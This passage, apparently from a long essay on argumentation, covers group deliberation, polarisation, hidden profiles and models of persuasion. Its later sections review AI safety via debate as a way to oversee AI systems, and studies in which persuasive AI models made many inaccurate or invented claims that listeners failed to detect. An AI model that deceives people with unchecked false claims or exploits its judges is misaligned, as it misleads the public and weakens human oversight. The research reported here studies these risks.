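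People can also make a question more demonstrable by collecting evidence. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, conclude that scientists have the same biases as everyone else but change their minds when they meet good arguments. They also conclude that scientists reason differently from laypeople because of the institutions of science. Those institutions provide experiments, which can supply information a debate lacked. It is much less clear what could do the same for a dispute about right and wrong.

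### What arguments can do for moral questions

Much of the debate about whether doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives is about facts. An opponent may believe that doctors can nearly always control the pain, and a supporter may believe that no patient would feel pressure from heirs. Evidence can correct either belief.

Arguments can also show people that their moral beliefs conflict. In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels challenged the common view that a doctor may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill him. He imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who will each inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but as he walks in, the boy slips, hits his head and goes under. Jones watches him drown. Most people think Jones behaved just as badly as Smith. If so, Rachels argued, killing is not in itself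 worse than letting someone die.

Someone who agrees about Jones but believes that killing is always worse has to change her mind about something, and the argument doesn't determine what. She might decide that a doctor may give a lethal injection after all, or that letting patients die is as bad as killing them and doctors should do neither. Or she might decide that Smith was slightly worse than Jones. The listener who had to doubt either Lucy or his belief that Gil is a doctor faced a similar choice, but he could look up Gil's age. When someone's principles and judgments about cases all fit together, they are in what John Rawls called "reflective equilibrium". Two people can apparently reach it with opposite views.

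Suppose one person thinks that a person's life is his own to end, and another thinks that nobody may end a human life. They agree on every relevant fact, and neither contradicts himself. There may then be no argument from premises they both accept to a conclusion one of them rejects. Moral argument can still work between people who share a principle, because they can often demonstrate what follows from it, though the conclusion is no more secure than the principle.

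### Is there a right answer to reach?

Philosophers disagree about whether one of these two people must be wrong. Moral realists think so, because they believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. To a realist, the two people are like jurors who disagree about whether the defendant did it, and the better argument has true premises that support its conclusion, whether or not it persuades anybody. On this view, the rates *a* and *b* have definite values for moral questions too, but nobody can measure them without first knowing the answers.

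Some philosophers are more hopeful that reflection will reveal the answer. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do is what we would all want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that everyday moral argument assumes we would converge. If he is right, a lasting disagreement suggests that somebody lacks information or has made a mistake. But actual agreement would be weak evidence of truth, since people may also agree because they grew up with the same customs or share an interest.

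Sharon Street (2006) raised a further difficulty for realists in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Natural selection has influenced what people value, for instance by making them care more about their own children than about strangers, and it would have done so whether or not these values matched any independent moral facts. People judge moral arguments partly by such reactions, as readers do when they decide how bad Jones was. So if realism is true, an argument could seem excellent to everyone and still lead them away from the truth. Realists can answer that careful reasoning can correct these reactions, as it has corrected many intuitions about physics. But physicists could use experiments to decide which intuitions to give up.

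Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind, but they differ about what that means for argument. Charles Stevenson, in *Ethics and Language* (1944), distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people who agree on all the facts may still want different things, and he thought almost any statement likely to change the other person's attitude could then serve as a reason. On this view, one argument about the remaining disagreement can be more persuasive than another, but neither can have a truth advantage, because the disagreement has no true answer.

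Other anti-realists think that people can be wrong about their own values. They hold that a person should value what she would value if she knew the facts and had reflected carefully, and that a better argument brings her closer to that. Each person then has a right answer to reach, but it may differ from her neighbour's. Suppose 100 people reflect as well as anyone can, and 60 conclude that the doctor may help the patient while 40 conclude that he may not. A realist has to say that at least 40 of them are mistaken, but an anti-realist of this kind can say that all 100 are right about what their own values require. Street, who holds such a view, accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a perfectly consistent Caligula who cared only about torturing people would not be making any mistake.

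It is also unclear which process of reflection should count. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that a person can be idealised in many ways, that these may lead to different values, and that there may be nothing about her that makes one of them correct. For example, a woman might end up supporting assisted dying if she read Rachels and then visited a hospice, but opposing it if she visited the hospice first. Unless there is a reason to prefer one order, neither view has a better claim to be what she really values, and an argument that moves her towards one moves her away from the other.

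One could avoid this by defining the right answer as whatever people would agree on after a good enough discussion. Jürgen Habermas holds something similar, that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion free of coercion. Actual discussions can still fall short of that ideal. But the definition guarantees that an ideal discussion never favours the wrong answer. Using Stanovich and West's principle to test for a truth advantage has the same problem.

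## When does discussion lead a group away from the truth?

Discussion may lead a group away from the right answer to a question, even when people could recognise that answer. Whether this happens depends a great deal on who is in the group and whether they want to be right.

### When everyone already agrees

In the 1960s, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students to discuss President de Gaulle, whom they tended to like, and Americans, whom they tended not to. After the discussions, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less, an effect psychologists call group polarisation.

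David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie later studied group discussion of political questions in Colorado. They put about 60 people into ten small groups, half of them of liberals from Boulder and half of conservatives from Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the conservatives' average support for an international treaty on global warming fell from about 5 to about 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. The liberals started above 9 and moved up slightly, so if there is a right answer about the treaty, at least one side moved away from it.

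In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), Sunstein had already generalised from such findings, arguing that discussion tends to move a group towards a more extreme version of the view its members already leaned towards. One reason is that people want to look good to the others, so they shift when they find out which way the group leans. Another is that most of the arguments they hear support the side the group already favours.

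Suppose five neighbours want their town to build a bypass. There are six good reasons to build it and six good reasons not to, and each neighbour knows three reasons for it and one against. They meet and mention only the reasons in favour. If they know all six between them, each goes home with six reasons for the bypass and still only one against. What they learned is true and deserves some weight, but they mistake it for a fair sample of the reasons. They probably also accept some bad reasons, because nobody wants to challenge a conclusion they all like. Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, traces polarisation to this one-sided scrutiny.

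A group can become more extreme without becoming more wrong. If the bypass is a good idea, the neighbours have become more confident of something true. But opponents of the bypass could hold their own meeting and become just as confident that it is a bad idea, so either group's confidence is weak evidence of who is right.

Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, reply that Sunstein's examples come mostly from groups whose members leaned the same way at the start. Groups that begin divided tend to move closer together. This fits Mercier's prediction that discussion gives good results only where people disagree. Mercier and Landemore add that people who agree have little reason to argue with each other, and usually do so because someone makes them, such as a psychologist running an experiment or a judge who wants a verdict. That seems too optimistic, because friends who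 share the same politics often spend whole evenings giving each other reasons for views they already hold.

Their reply could also be hard to disprove. They say that polarisation happens when no other opinion is present, "or expressed, or listened to". If a divided group polarised, a defender of the theory could always say that its members hadn't listened. The claim is testable only if researchers measure disagreement before the discussion starts.

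### Bringing in the other side

A deliberative poll is a discussion designed to include disagreement. The organisers invite a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material and put them in small groups with trained moderators. The groups prepare questions for a panel of rival experts and politicians, and the participants fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after.

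Mercier and Landemore describe a Danish study by Kasper Hansen that compares a deliberative weekend with ordinary conversation. When participants discussed the issue with family and friends, they mostly learned facts that supported the view they already held. During the weekend, they learned more of the facts that supported the other side.

In 2019, James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for an event called America in One Room. Before the event, 79 percent of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally, and afterwards 40 percent did. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. The parties moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

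These changes are large, but they don't show that the participants got closer to the right answer about newborns' bonds, because nobody knows what it is. The briefing material alone might also have changed people's minds, but Mercier and Landemore point to earlier polls in which a comparison group that received the same information without discussing it changed its views much less or not at all. They concede that this shows only that discussion changes attitudes, not that it improves them. The participants may also have told each other new facts, and the available evidence can't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of argument.

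### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also miss the right answer when nobody is biased and every argument its members hear is sound. Suppose three people have to hire either Ann or Bob. Ann has six strengths and Bob has four, all equally important, so Ann is the better choice. Each person knows all four of Bob's strengths but only two of Ann's, and each knows a different two, so all three prefer Bob.

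They could discover their mistake by telling each other everything. But suppose each person mentions any given fact she knows with a probability of one third. A fact that *n* people know then comes up with a probability of:

1 − (2/3)^*n*

All three members know each of Bob's strengths, so each has a 70 percent chance of coming up, compared with 33 percent for each of Ann's. The committee will discuss an average of 2.8 of Bob's strengths and two of Ann's. Each member will then know all four of Bob's strengths and three or four of Ann's, including the two they already knew, so the committee will probably hire Bob. If the members also have a myside bias, Ann's chances are even worse, because all three will be looking for reasons to hire Bob.

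Groups often miss the best option when each member has seen only a misleading part of the information, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every student had read all the information, more than 80 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each student saw a misleading part of it, fewer than a quarter did.

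Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew, and they were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

This failure can happen even when the truth advantage is large. If somebody listed all ten strengths, the committee would probably see at once that Ann was better, but no one can list them because no one knows all ten.

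Disagreement helps here too. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues found that groups uncovered hidden profiles more often if their members initially preferred different candidates, even when nobody preferred the best one. People who have to defend their choice have a reason to bring up facts the others don't know.

Groups sometimes make good use of what their members know. Mercier and Landemore describe an experiment in which people estimated how many Americans die of various causes, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and nearly a third of them did better than their best member. Many of the better answers lay outside the range of the members' first guesses, so these groups weren't just picking out an expert or averaging their guesses. But unlike in a hidden profile experiment, the researchers hadn't arranged the facts to mislead everyone in the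 same direction.

### When being right doesn't pay

The members of the hiring committee at least want the better candidate. Mercier expects discussion to help when people share an incentive to get the answer right. A listener who loses nothing by being wrong has little reason to demand good arguments.

Williams (2022) argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that when people would rather hold a particular belief than a true one, they create a demand for reasons to believe it, and others compete to supply those reasons in return for money, attention or status. A belief may make people feel better about themselves or show their friends that they are loyal. But people can't simply decide to believe something. No amount of money could make you sincerely believe that the moon is made of cheese, for example. You would need something that looked to you like evidence.

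Suppose a man's favourite politician is accused of taking bribes. His vote won't decide the election, so he loses almost nothing if he is wrong about the bribes, but he might lose friends if he turned against her. A commentator who argues that the accusations are false gives him what he wants and gains a regular reader. If the commentator showed him that they were true, he would probably read someone else. Competition between commentators may then produce arguments that are more and more convincing to people who already want to be convinced.

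Williams suspects that people need reasons for their beliefs because they have to be able to defend those beliefs to others, an idea he takes partly from Mercier and Sperber. If he is right, the ability that the argumentative theory describes also creates the market for such reasons. Mercier has also written about a "market for justifications".

Williams calls his article speculative, and he accepts that evidence can change minds. He cites experiments in which people gave up a welcome opinion once the evidence against it became overwhelming. The believers in conspiracy theories who changed their minds after a chatbot answered their objections may be another example. But those conversations gave every believer a patient opponent, whereas customers in the market Williams describes can walk away from one.

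In science, people with selfish motives can still serve the truth. According to Levy, scientists get the greatest rewards for overturning accepted findings, and anonymous review lets a junior researcher criticise a famous one without fear. A scientist may be as attached to her theory as a voter is to his politician, but her rivals can build careers by showing that she is wrong. By contrast, a commentator who corrects her own side's mistakes is more likely to lose her audience than to be rewarded.

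### Does talking make a crowd wiser?

Even people who want to be right might do better to vote without talking, because discussion could make their opinions less independent. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they all decide independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 copy the same person, that drops to 60 percent.

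In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested this on 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns. They seated people in groups that averaged about 60 and gave each group one problem. As in Claidière's experiment with students in Lyon, people first thought in silence and then talked to their neighbours, this time for ten minutes.

After discussion, the share of right answers rose from 12 to 84 percent on the Paul and Linda problem, and from 41 to 91 percent on a version of the bat-and-ball problem with a baguette and a sweet. Before the discussion, most people were right in only two of the 13 groups that worked on these problems, so a vote would usually have produced the wrong answer. Afterwards, most people were right in all 13.

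Other groups guessed how many lifts there are in the Empire State Building (73) or how many goals players scored in the 2010 World Cup (145). On the World Cup question, the average person's error fell from 96 goals to 52. But the average of each group's guesses was no more accurate than before.

Discussion can make individual guesses more accurate without improving their average. Suppose the correct number of goals is 145, and one person guesses 95 while another guesses 195. Each is wrong by 50, but their average is exactly right. If they talk and move to 125 and 165, each is wrong by only 20, and the average is still 145. Discussion helped individuals mainly by removing wild guesses, which averaging would have cancelled out anyway. On the lifts question, nearly everyone had guessed too low. Discussion moved the guesses up, so the average improved in all six groups.

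Discussion therefore did no damage on any of the four problems. But the conditions were favourable, because the visitors to the science fair had no side to defend and no personal stake in questions such as how many lifts there are in a skyscraper.

### Simulating biased groups

Computer simulations let researchers change one feature of a group at a time, although the results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) simulate a group that has to find out which of two options works better. Each member tries the option she currently prefers and shares her results. Biased members sometimes ignore results that don't fit what they believe. Moderately biased groups learn more slowly than unbiased ones but choose the better option more often, because they are less likely to abandon it after a run of bad luck.

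In this model, people keep testing the options, and the better one really does produce better results in the long run. The truth has an advantage from the start, and bias helps by giving it time to show. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, took that advantage away. They assumed that:

- The question has two possible answers, and the members lean slightly towards the right one on average, though some are confident and wrong.
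- A randomly chosen member gives an argument for the answer she prefers, everyone else adjusts their confidence, and then another member speaks.
- Arguments for the wrong answer are as strong, on average, as arguments for the right one.
- Biased listeners give extra weight to arguments for their own side and too little to the others.

Before the discussion, the majority was right in about 84 percent of the simulated groups. After a discussion among unbiased members, it was right in only 65 percent of groups of 11 and 52 percent of groups of 501, little better than a coin toss. Unbiased members always ended up agreeing with each other, but the answer they agreed on depended largely on who happened to speak and how good her argument was.

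Baccini and colleagues assumed that good and bad conclusions get equally good arguments, so their result shows what a group risks by discussing a question when that is true, not that real discussions do harm. The members start with many separate opinions, which together are some evidence of the truth, and end with a single shared opinion, which is much weaker evidence.

When everyone was equally biased, small groups kept more of their correct majorities, but only because fewer people changed their minds. They still did worse than if they had voted before talking. Groups did better when the members who were right were more stubborn than those who were wrong, and worse when it was the other way round. This doesn't work as advice, because people who are wrong also think they are right, so telling people to be stubborn when they are right would make both sides stubborn.

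Astola, Bland and Alfano (*Mandevillian vices*, 2024) object that real groups often give people different roles. In a criminal trial, each lawyer argues for one side and the jury listens to both. In a deliberative poll, partisan experts argue in front of citizens who are willing to change their minds. Baccini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing speakers at random leaves out such procedures. Assigning roles could solve the problem of stubbornness, since a court can ask for biased lawyers and open-minded jurors without knowing who is right. But it wouldn't help if the lawyer with the worse case argued as persuasively as the other.

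### Jurors who speak only when they disagree

Groups can go wrong even if nobody is biased and the evidence as a whole favours the truth. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) model a group that has to choose between two options. For example, suppose a very large jury is trying a guilty man. Of 100 pieces of evidence, 60 point to his guilt and 40 to his innocence. Each juror starts with the same number of pieces, drawn at random, and votes for whichever side more of them support.

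Jurors who disagree with the majority then reveal all the evidence they have for their own side. Jurors who agree with the majority say nothing, because they see no mistake to correct. The other jurors believe this evidence, and everyone votes again. The discussion ends when nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to say.

Suppose there are 60 pieces of evidence for guilt and 40 for innocence, and each juror starts with 21 of the 100. On average, about 13 of a juror's pieces point to guilt and eight to innocence, so most jurors correctly vote guilty. But in a very large jury, the minority who vote innocent will almost certainly have all 40 pieces for innocence between them. Once they share these, every juror knows 40 reasons to acquit and at most 21 to convict, so they all vote innocent. The discussion ends because nobody disagrees any more, and the jurors never share the evidence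 for guilt.

The result depends on how much each juror knew at the start:

| Evidence each juror starts with | What happens in a very large jury |
|---|---|
| 40 pieces or fewer | Most are right at first, then everyone is wrong |
| 41 to about 65 | Most are right, then most are wrong, then everyone is right |
| About 69 to 79 | Most are right and stay right |
| 80 or more | Nobody is wrong at any point |

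(Bauer and Haret proved this for odd numbers of pieces, which rule out ties.)

In the second row, a few jurors happen to start with more than 40 pieces of evidence for guilt, so they still vote guilty after hearing everything on the other side. Because they are now the minority, they speak up, and their 60 pieces of evidence persuade the others to vote guilty. Bauer and Haret admit that the first row is probably more realistic, because people rarely know that much of the evidence before they form an opinion.

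In their simulations, a group whose members start with little evidence can do better if the evidence for the right answer is somewhat harder to find. Those who favor that answer then start out as a minority, so they speak first.

The model assumes that jurors never lie, can't reject a piece of evidence, however weak, and, most importantly, keep quiet when they are in the majority. If everyone revealed what they knew at the start, a large jury would have all 100 pieces of evidence and reach the right verdict at once. Real majorities usually argue for their view, and a myside bias would make them more likely to mention the evidence for guilt while they still believed the defendant was guilty. A foreman could also prevent the mistake by asking the majority for its reasons before the jury votes again.

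## Do good arguments win when people reflect before judging?

Suppose the foreman makes sure each juror keeps hearing the case against the verdict that juror currently favours. The number of jurors who end up right will depend on *a*, the rate at which arguments correct people who are wrong, and *b*, the rate at which they mislead people who are right.

### Where repeated argument leads

Say that a share *p* of the jurors are right, and that in each round everyone hears one argument against their current view. After the round, those who are right are the people who were right and held firm, plus the people who were wrong and switched:

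*p* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*

This share stops changing once equal numbers of people switch in each direction, which happens when *p* × *b* equals (1 − *p*) × *a*. Solving for *p* gives the share who are right in the long run:

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The formula doesn't include the share who were right at the start, so with *a* at 30 percent and *b* at 10 percent, 75 percent end up right whatever that share was. A group in which 10 percent start out right reaches 36 percent after one round, 52 percent after two and 61 percent after three. A group in which 95 percent start out right falls to 87 percent after one round and 82 percent after two, because it has few wrong people to correct and many right people to mislead.

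If *a* and *b* are equal, half the group ends up right, whether both rates are 2 percent or 40 percent. The group gets there sooner when the rates are higher.

If the argumentative theory is correct and *a* is larger than *b*, most people will therefore end up right. But reflection improves on snap judgments only if the share of people who were right beforehand is lower than the long-run share given by the formula. Reflection should help a lot on a question that fools nearly everyone, such as the bat-and-ball problem, but it could make answers worse on one that most people get right at once.

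### When one side argues more

A company with a large advertising budget can reach people far more often than its critics can. If people who are right hear opposing arguments *k* times as often as people who are wrong do, the long-run share becomes:

*a* / (*a* + *k* × *b*)

If *a* is 40 percent and *b* is 10 percent for a question, 80 percent of people end up right when both sides argue equally often. That share falls to 50 percent when the wrong side argues four times as often, the same result as if good and bad arguments were equally persuasive and equally common. It falls to 33 percent when the wrong side argues eight times as often.

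Each argument for the truth is still four times as likely to persuade a listener as each argument against it. The wrong side has made up for this by arguing more often, which it can always do unless *b* is zero. On the Paul and Linda problem, where *a* was about 42 percent, the experiments can't rule out a *b* of 7 percent. In that case, the wrong side could cancel the advantage by arguing six times as often.

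### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the two rates never change, that people have no memory of earlier arguments, and that they give every argument equal attention. Unequal attention is the easiest of these problems to account for. For example, if people who are wrong ignore three out of four opposing arguments, the effect is the same as a *k* of four.

The assumption that people have no memory is much less realistic. Someone who has rejected an argument three times will probably reject it a fourth time, so people in real groups may stop changing their answers long before the group reaches the predicted share. Memory can also favor the correct answer, because a person who has worked through the proof that the ball costs 5 cents should be harder to talk out of it than someone who guessed.

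Fixed rates are just as doubtful, because people differ. Half of a group might be able to follow a proof, so that 60 percent of them accept it each time they hear it and none ever abandon it. The other half might be unable to follow any argument on the subject, and so never switch. On average, *a* is then 30 percent and *b* is zero, so the formula predicts that everybody will end up right, including the people who never switch.

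The formula also assumes a steady supply of arguments for both sides. That suits leaflets, which can keep arriving however few people agree with them, but in a conversation the arguments come from the members themselves. If each person hears one randomly chosen member per round, an answer that few people hold will get few hearings. With the same 30 and 10 percent as before, a group that starts with 10 percent right would have only 22 percent right after five rounds. A large group would eventually reach 100 percent, since wrong arguments become rare as their supporters do. If *b* were larger than *a*, the share would fall to zero.

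### Comparing ways to reflect

People can reflect in several ways, and the argumentative theory gives different reasons for hope about each:

| Procedure | What to expect if the theory is right |
|---|---|
| Thinking alone | People find reasons for the answer they already have. Few of them switch, and some become more extreme. |
| Reading one side | Readers who disagree examine the argument closely and accept it if it is strong. Readers who agree barely examine it. |
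| Reading both sides | Each reader meets at least one argument that he has a motive to examine, but nobody answers his objections. |
| Discussion among people who disagree | Members examine each other's arguments and answer each other's objections, so *a* should be well above *b*. |
| Debate before a judge | Each debater looks for faults in the other's case, and the judge only has to evaluate. |

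The logic puzzle experiments broadly fit this. Asking people to justify their answers on their own hardly helped, but a single written proof persuaded many people, and discussion worked even better. Showing people the opposing argument as well made little difference.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, compared ways of preparing for a political discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat, such as police use of live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes writing down their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others worked through the same points with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions. The rest watched an unrelated video.

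The results for people who wrote by themselves were roughly what Mercier would expect. They took slightly more extreme positions than the people who had watched the video, and their groups discussed the policy no better. But they also rated their own understanding of the policy lower, so thinking by themselves had shown them some gaps in what they knew. Philip Fernbach and his colleagues had found in 2013 that people become less extreme when they have to explain step by step how a policy would work, rather than list reasons for it. The effect of reflecting alone therefore depends partly on what people reflect about.

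The groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher on an index of discussion quality, based on giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. About 62 percent of them scored above the median video group, compared with an expected 50 percent if the chatbot had made no difference. The improvement appeared in groups whose members disagreed from the start. In the 88 groups without opponents, discussions were worse overall and the chatbot made no detectable difference, but with only about 30 such groups in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

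This is good news about how people argue, but it can't show that they got closer to the truth, because nobody knows the right answers to these policy questions. The scoring is also a problem, because Li and colleagues rated the messages with the same language model that had prepared some of the participants. They checked its ratings against those of another model and of people, but it might still give higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged.

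Participants in all three conditions changed their opinions by about the same amount overall, between 0.7 and 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but those who had talked to the chatbot made more of that change before the discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported a similar pattern in 2003: members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion. This needn't contradict Mercier and Sperber, since a juror who reads both sides' evidence is not really thinking alone. But the pattern suggests that some of the benefit people credit to discussion may come from the preparation.

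### One adviser or two

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used questions that have right answers but on which people hold strong opinions. Half of their 68 participants accepted the scientific consensus about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Each participant judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

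In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In others, two copies of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, argued for opposite answers and tried to rebut each other. Both kinds of session lasted three rounds, and participants could ask questions. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report make it possible to work out how many people switched in each direction:

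| | Wrong people who switched | Right people who switched | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, when it opposed the person's answer | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) | 63% | 59% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 61% | 60% |
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 63% | 70% |

Only the top row measures *a* and *b* in the strict sense. Correct answers had an advantage there, but a far smaller one than on the puzzles. Half of the people who were right gave way, whereas almost nobody who was right did so on the puzzles.

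The single adviser left people slightly less accurate, even though wrong people switched more readily (46 percent) than right ones (31 percent). This can happen because, under the long-run formula, a group with those rates should settle at about 60 percent right, and 61 percent were already right before the adviser said anything. With the rates from the debates, the group would settle at about 75 percent.

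Compared with the single adviser, the debates halved the share of people who started with the right answer and then switched away from it. This was their whole benefit, since they did not correct more people than the adviser did. That makes sense if a second debater helps mostly by exposing bad arguments that would otherwise have persuaded people.

People who accepted the scientific consensus benefited most from debate, and were 15 percentage points more accurate after one than after hearing a single adviser. For the sceptics, the difference was 5 points and not significant, largely because the single adviser had done them less harm. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, 61 percent of the consensus group gave up a right one, compared with 39 percent of the sceptics, perhaps because people who distrust official sources also distrust chatbots.

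These figures are less certain than the number of sessions suggests, because the same 68 people took part in nearly 900 of them. The two debaters were also equally good at arguing and had access to the same kind of evidence. Since no participants read both cases without rebuttals, we can't tell whether the rebuttals helped or seeing both sides would have been enough.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

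*AI safety via debate* proposed debates of this kind as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their human judges. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater trained only to win will learn to tell the truth, because an equally capable opponent would expose a lie.

Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but Bob can. He makes her say how many there are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, wherever she hides the error. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

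The judge only needs to add a few figures and check one fact, without understanding the whole question. This resembles the division of labour that Mercier and Sperber see between speakers and listeners. A good opponent also finds the flaws that a lazy judge would miss.

In the first test of the idea, the judge was an image classifier, a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When two other programs took turns choosing the pixels, one supporting the true digit and the other a false one, the true digit won 89 percent of the time. The program supporting the false digit had to name that digit at the start and keep to it. When it could switch digits during the game, the true digit won only 74 percent of the time.

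The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, however, and the prime number example depends on Bob being able to find Alice's error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes arguments so complex that an honest opponent can only guess where the flaw is. Many questions don't break down into checkable pieces. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the choice of a restaurant and the choice of an immigration policy as examples where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

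A human judge might also already believe a falsehood that Alice opens with, and reject the premises on which Bob's rebuttal depends. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested remedies including training judges, selecting good ones and taking a majority vote among several. But a vote would make things worse if most of the judges shared the false belief.

Since AI systems of the time couldn't debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed using people as both debaters and judges. They suspected that a judge who is biased but willing to correct herself would do better with debaters than without them, while a judge who accepts whatever suits her would do worse, because the debaters would learn to exploit her. There might then be a threshold of ability above which debate leads judges towards the truth and below which it leads them away from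 it. Carro and colleagues' finding that debate corrected the judgments of humans but not of weaker AI models is consistent with such a threshold.

Irving and Askell also listed what a good test question for debate needs. One requirement is that a debater can't write out a full proof, because the opponent would then have nothing useful to add. This rules out the puzzles that give the argumentative theory its best evidence, such as the bat and ball problem. So the success of arguments about that problem is little evidence that debate will work on questions whose full justification is too long for anyone to read.

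The researchers' own informal trials had mixed results. In one game, two debaters could see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge could not. The honest debater usually won, but possibly only because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, and an AI system might not have that difficulty. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who had been present throughout still picked the liar, having misunderstood the question without the honest debater realising it. The researchers let a judge ask questions the next time.

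Short debates with little exchange may not help at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cites earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and others, in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' answers to reading-comprehension questions. The COVID-19 debates were longer and let judges ask questions, which could explain why they worked better, but the topic and the debaters were also different.

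### More claims than anyone can check

In a formal debate, both sides get equal time, which keeps *k* at one. Outside formal debates, an AI system can argue with millions of people at once and never runs out of things to say. Its listeners also lack much of the information they normally use to decide whom to trust.

When people can't check a claim themselves, they can still consider who is making it. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that this is often reasonable. For example, a conservative institute's argument for a carbon tax is different evidence from the same argument made by an environmental group, because the institute may annoy its supporters. A chatbot that will argue for either side on request gives up nothing by taking one. A listener who has never dealt with the chatbot also has no record of its past mistakes, and it may have no reputation with that listener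 to lose.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models that argued for assigned political positions. The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. With those instructions, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

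The researchers then estimated which combinations of model, training and instructions would persuade people most. With those combinations, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of about six claims and 16 percent across all conditions. A listener would therefore hear six or seven false claims per conversation rather than about one.

The false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than the true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Its persuasiveness depended on how many claims it made. A speaker who doesn't have to be accurate can produce claims more easily, so she may gain from lying even if each lie is no more convincing than the truth.

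In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared an AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had time to prepare, but the AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a person, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

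Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to one about every 23 seconds. Few people could check claims at that speed, and participants apparently didn't notice which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's impression that it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

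This is hard to reconcile with an optimistic view of epistemic vigilance. Coherence checking is little help with a claim about, say, the cost of a particular housing scheme, because most people have no beliefs about it. They would have to look it up or trust the speaker. The participants were talking to strangers about policy questions with no agreed right answer, so we can't learn from the experiment how often people would give up a true belief that they had good reason to hold.

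Most of the persuasion also didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Mercier could reasonably see this as support for his view that mass persuasion mostly fails, though even a temporary change of mind can affect a vote cast the day after the conversation.

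A second AI that answered the first might protect listeners, as the second debater did in the COVID-19 experiment. But none of these persuasion experiments set an honest AI against a deceptive one in front of the same person, so they can't show which would win.

### When language models argue with each other

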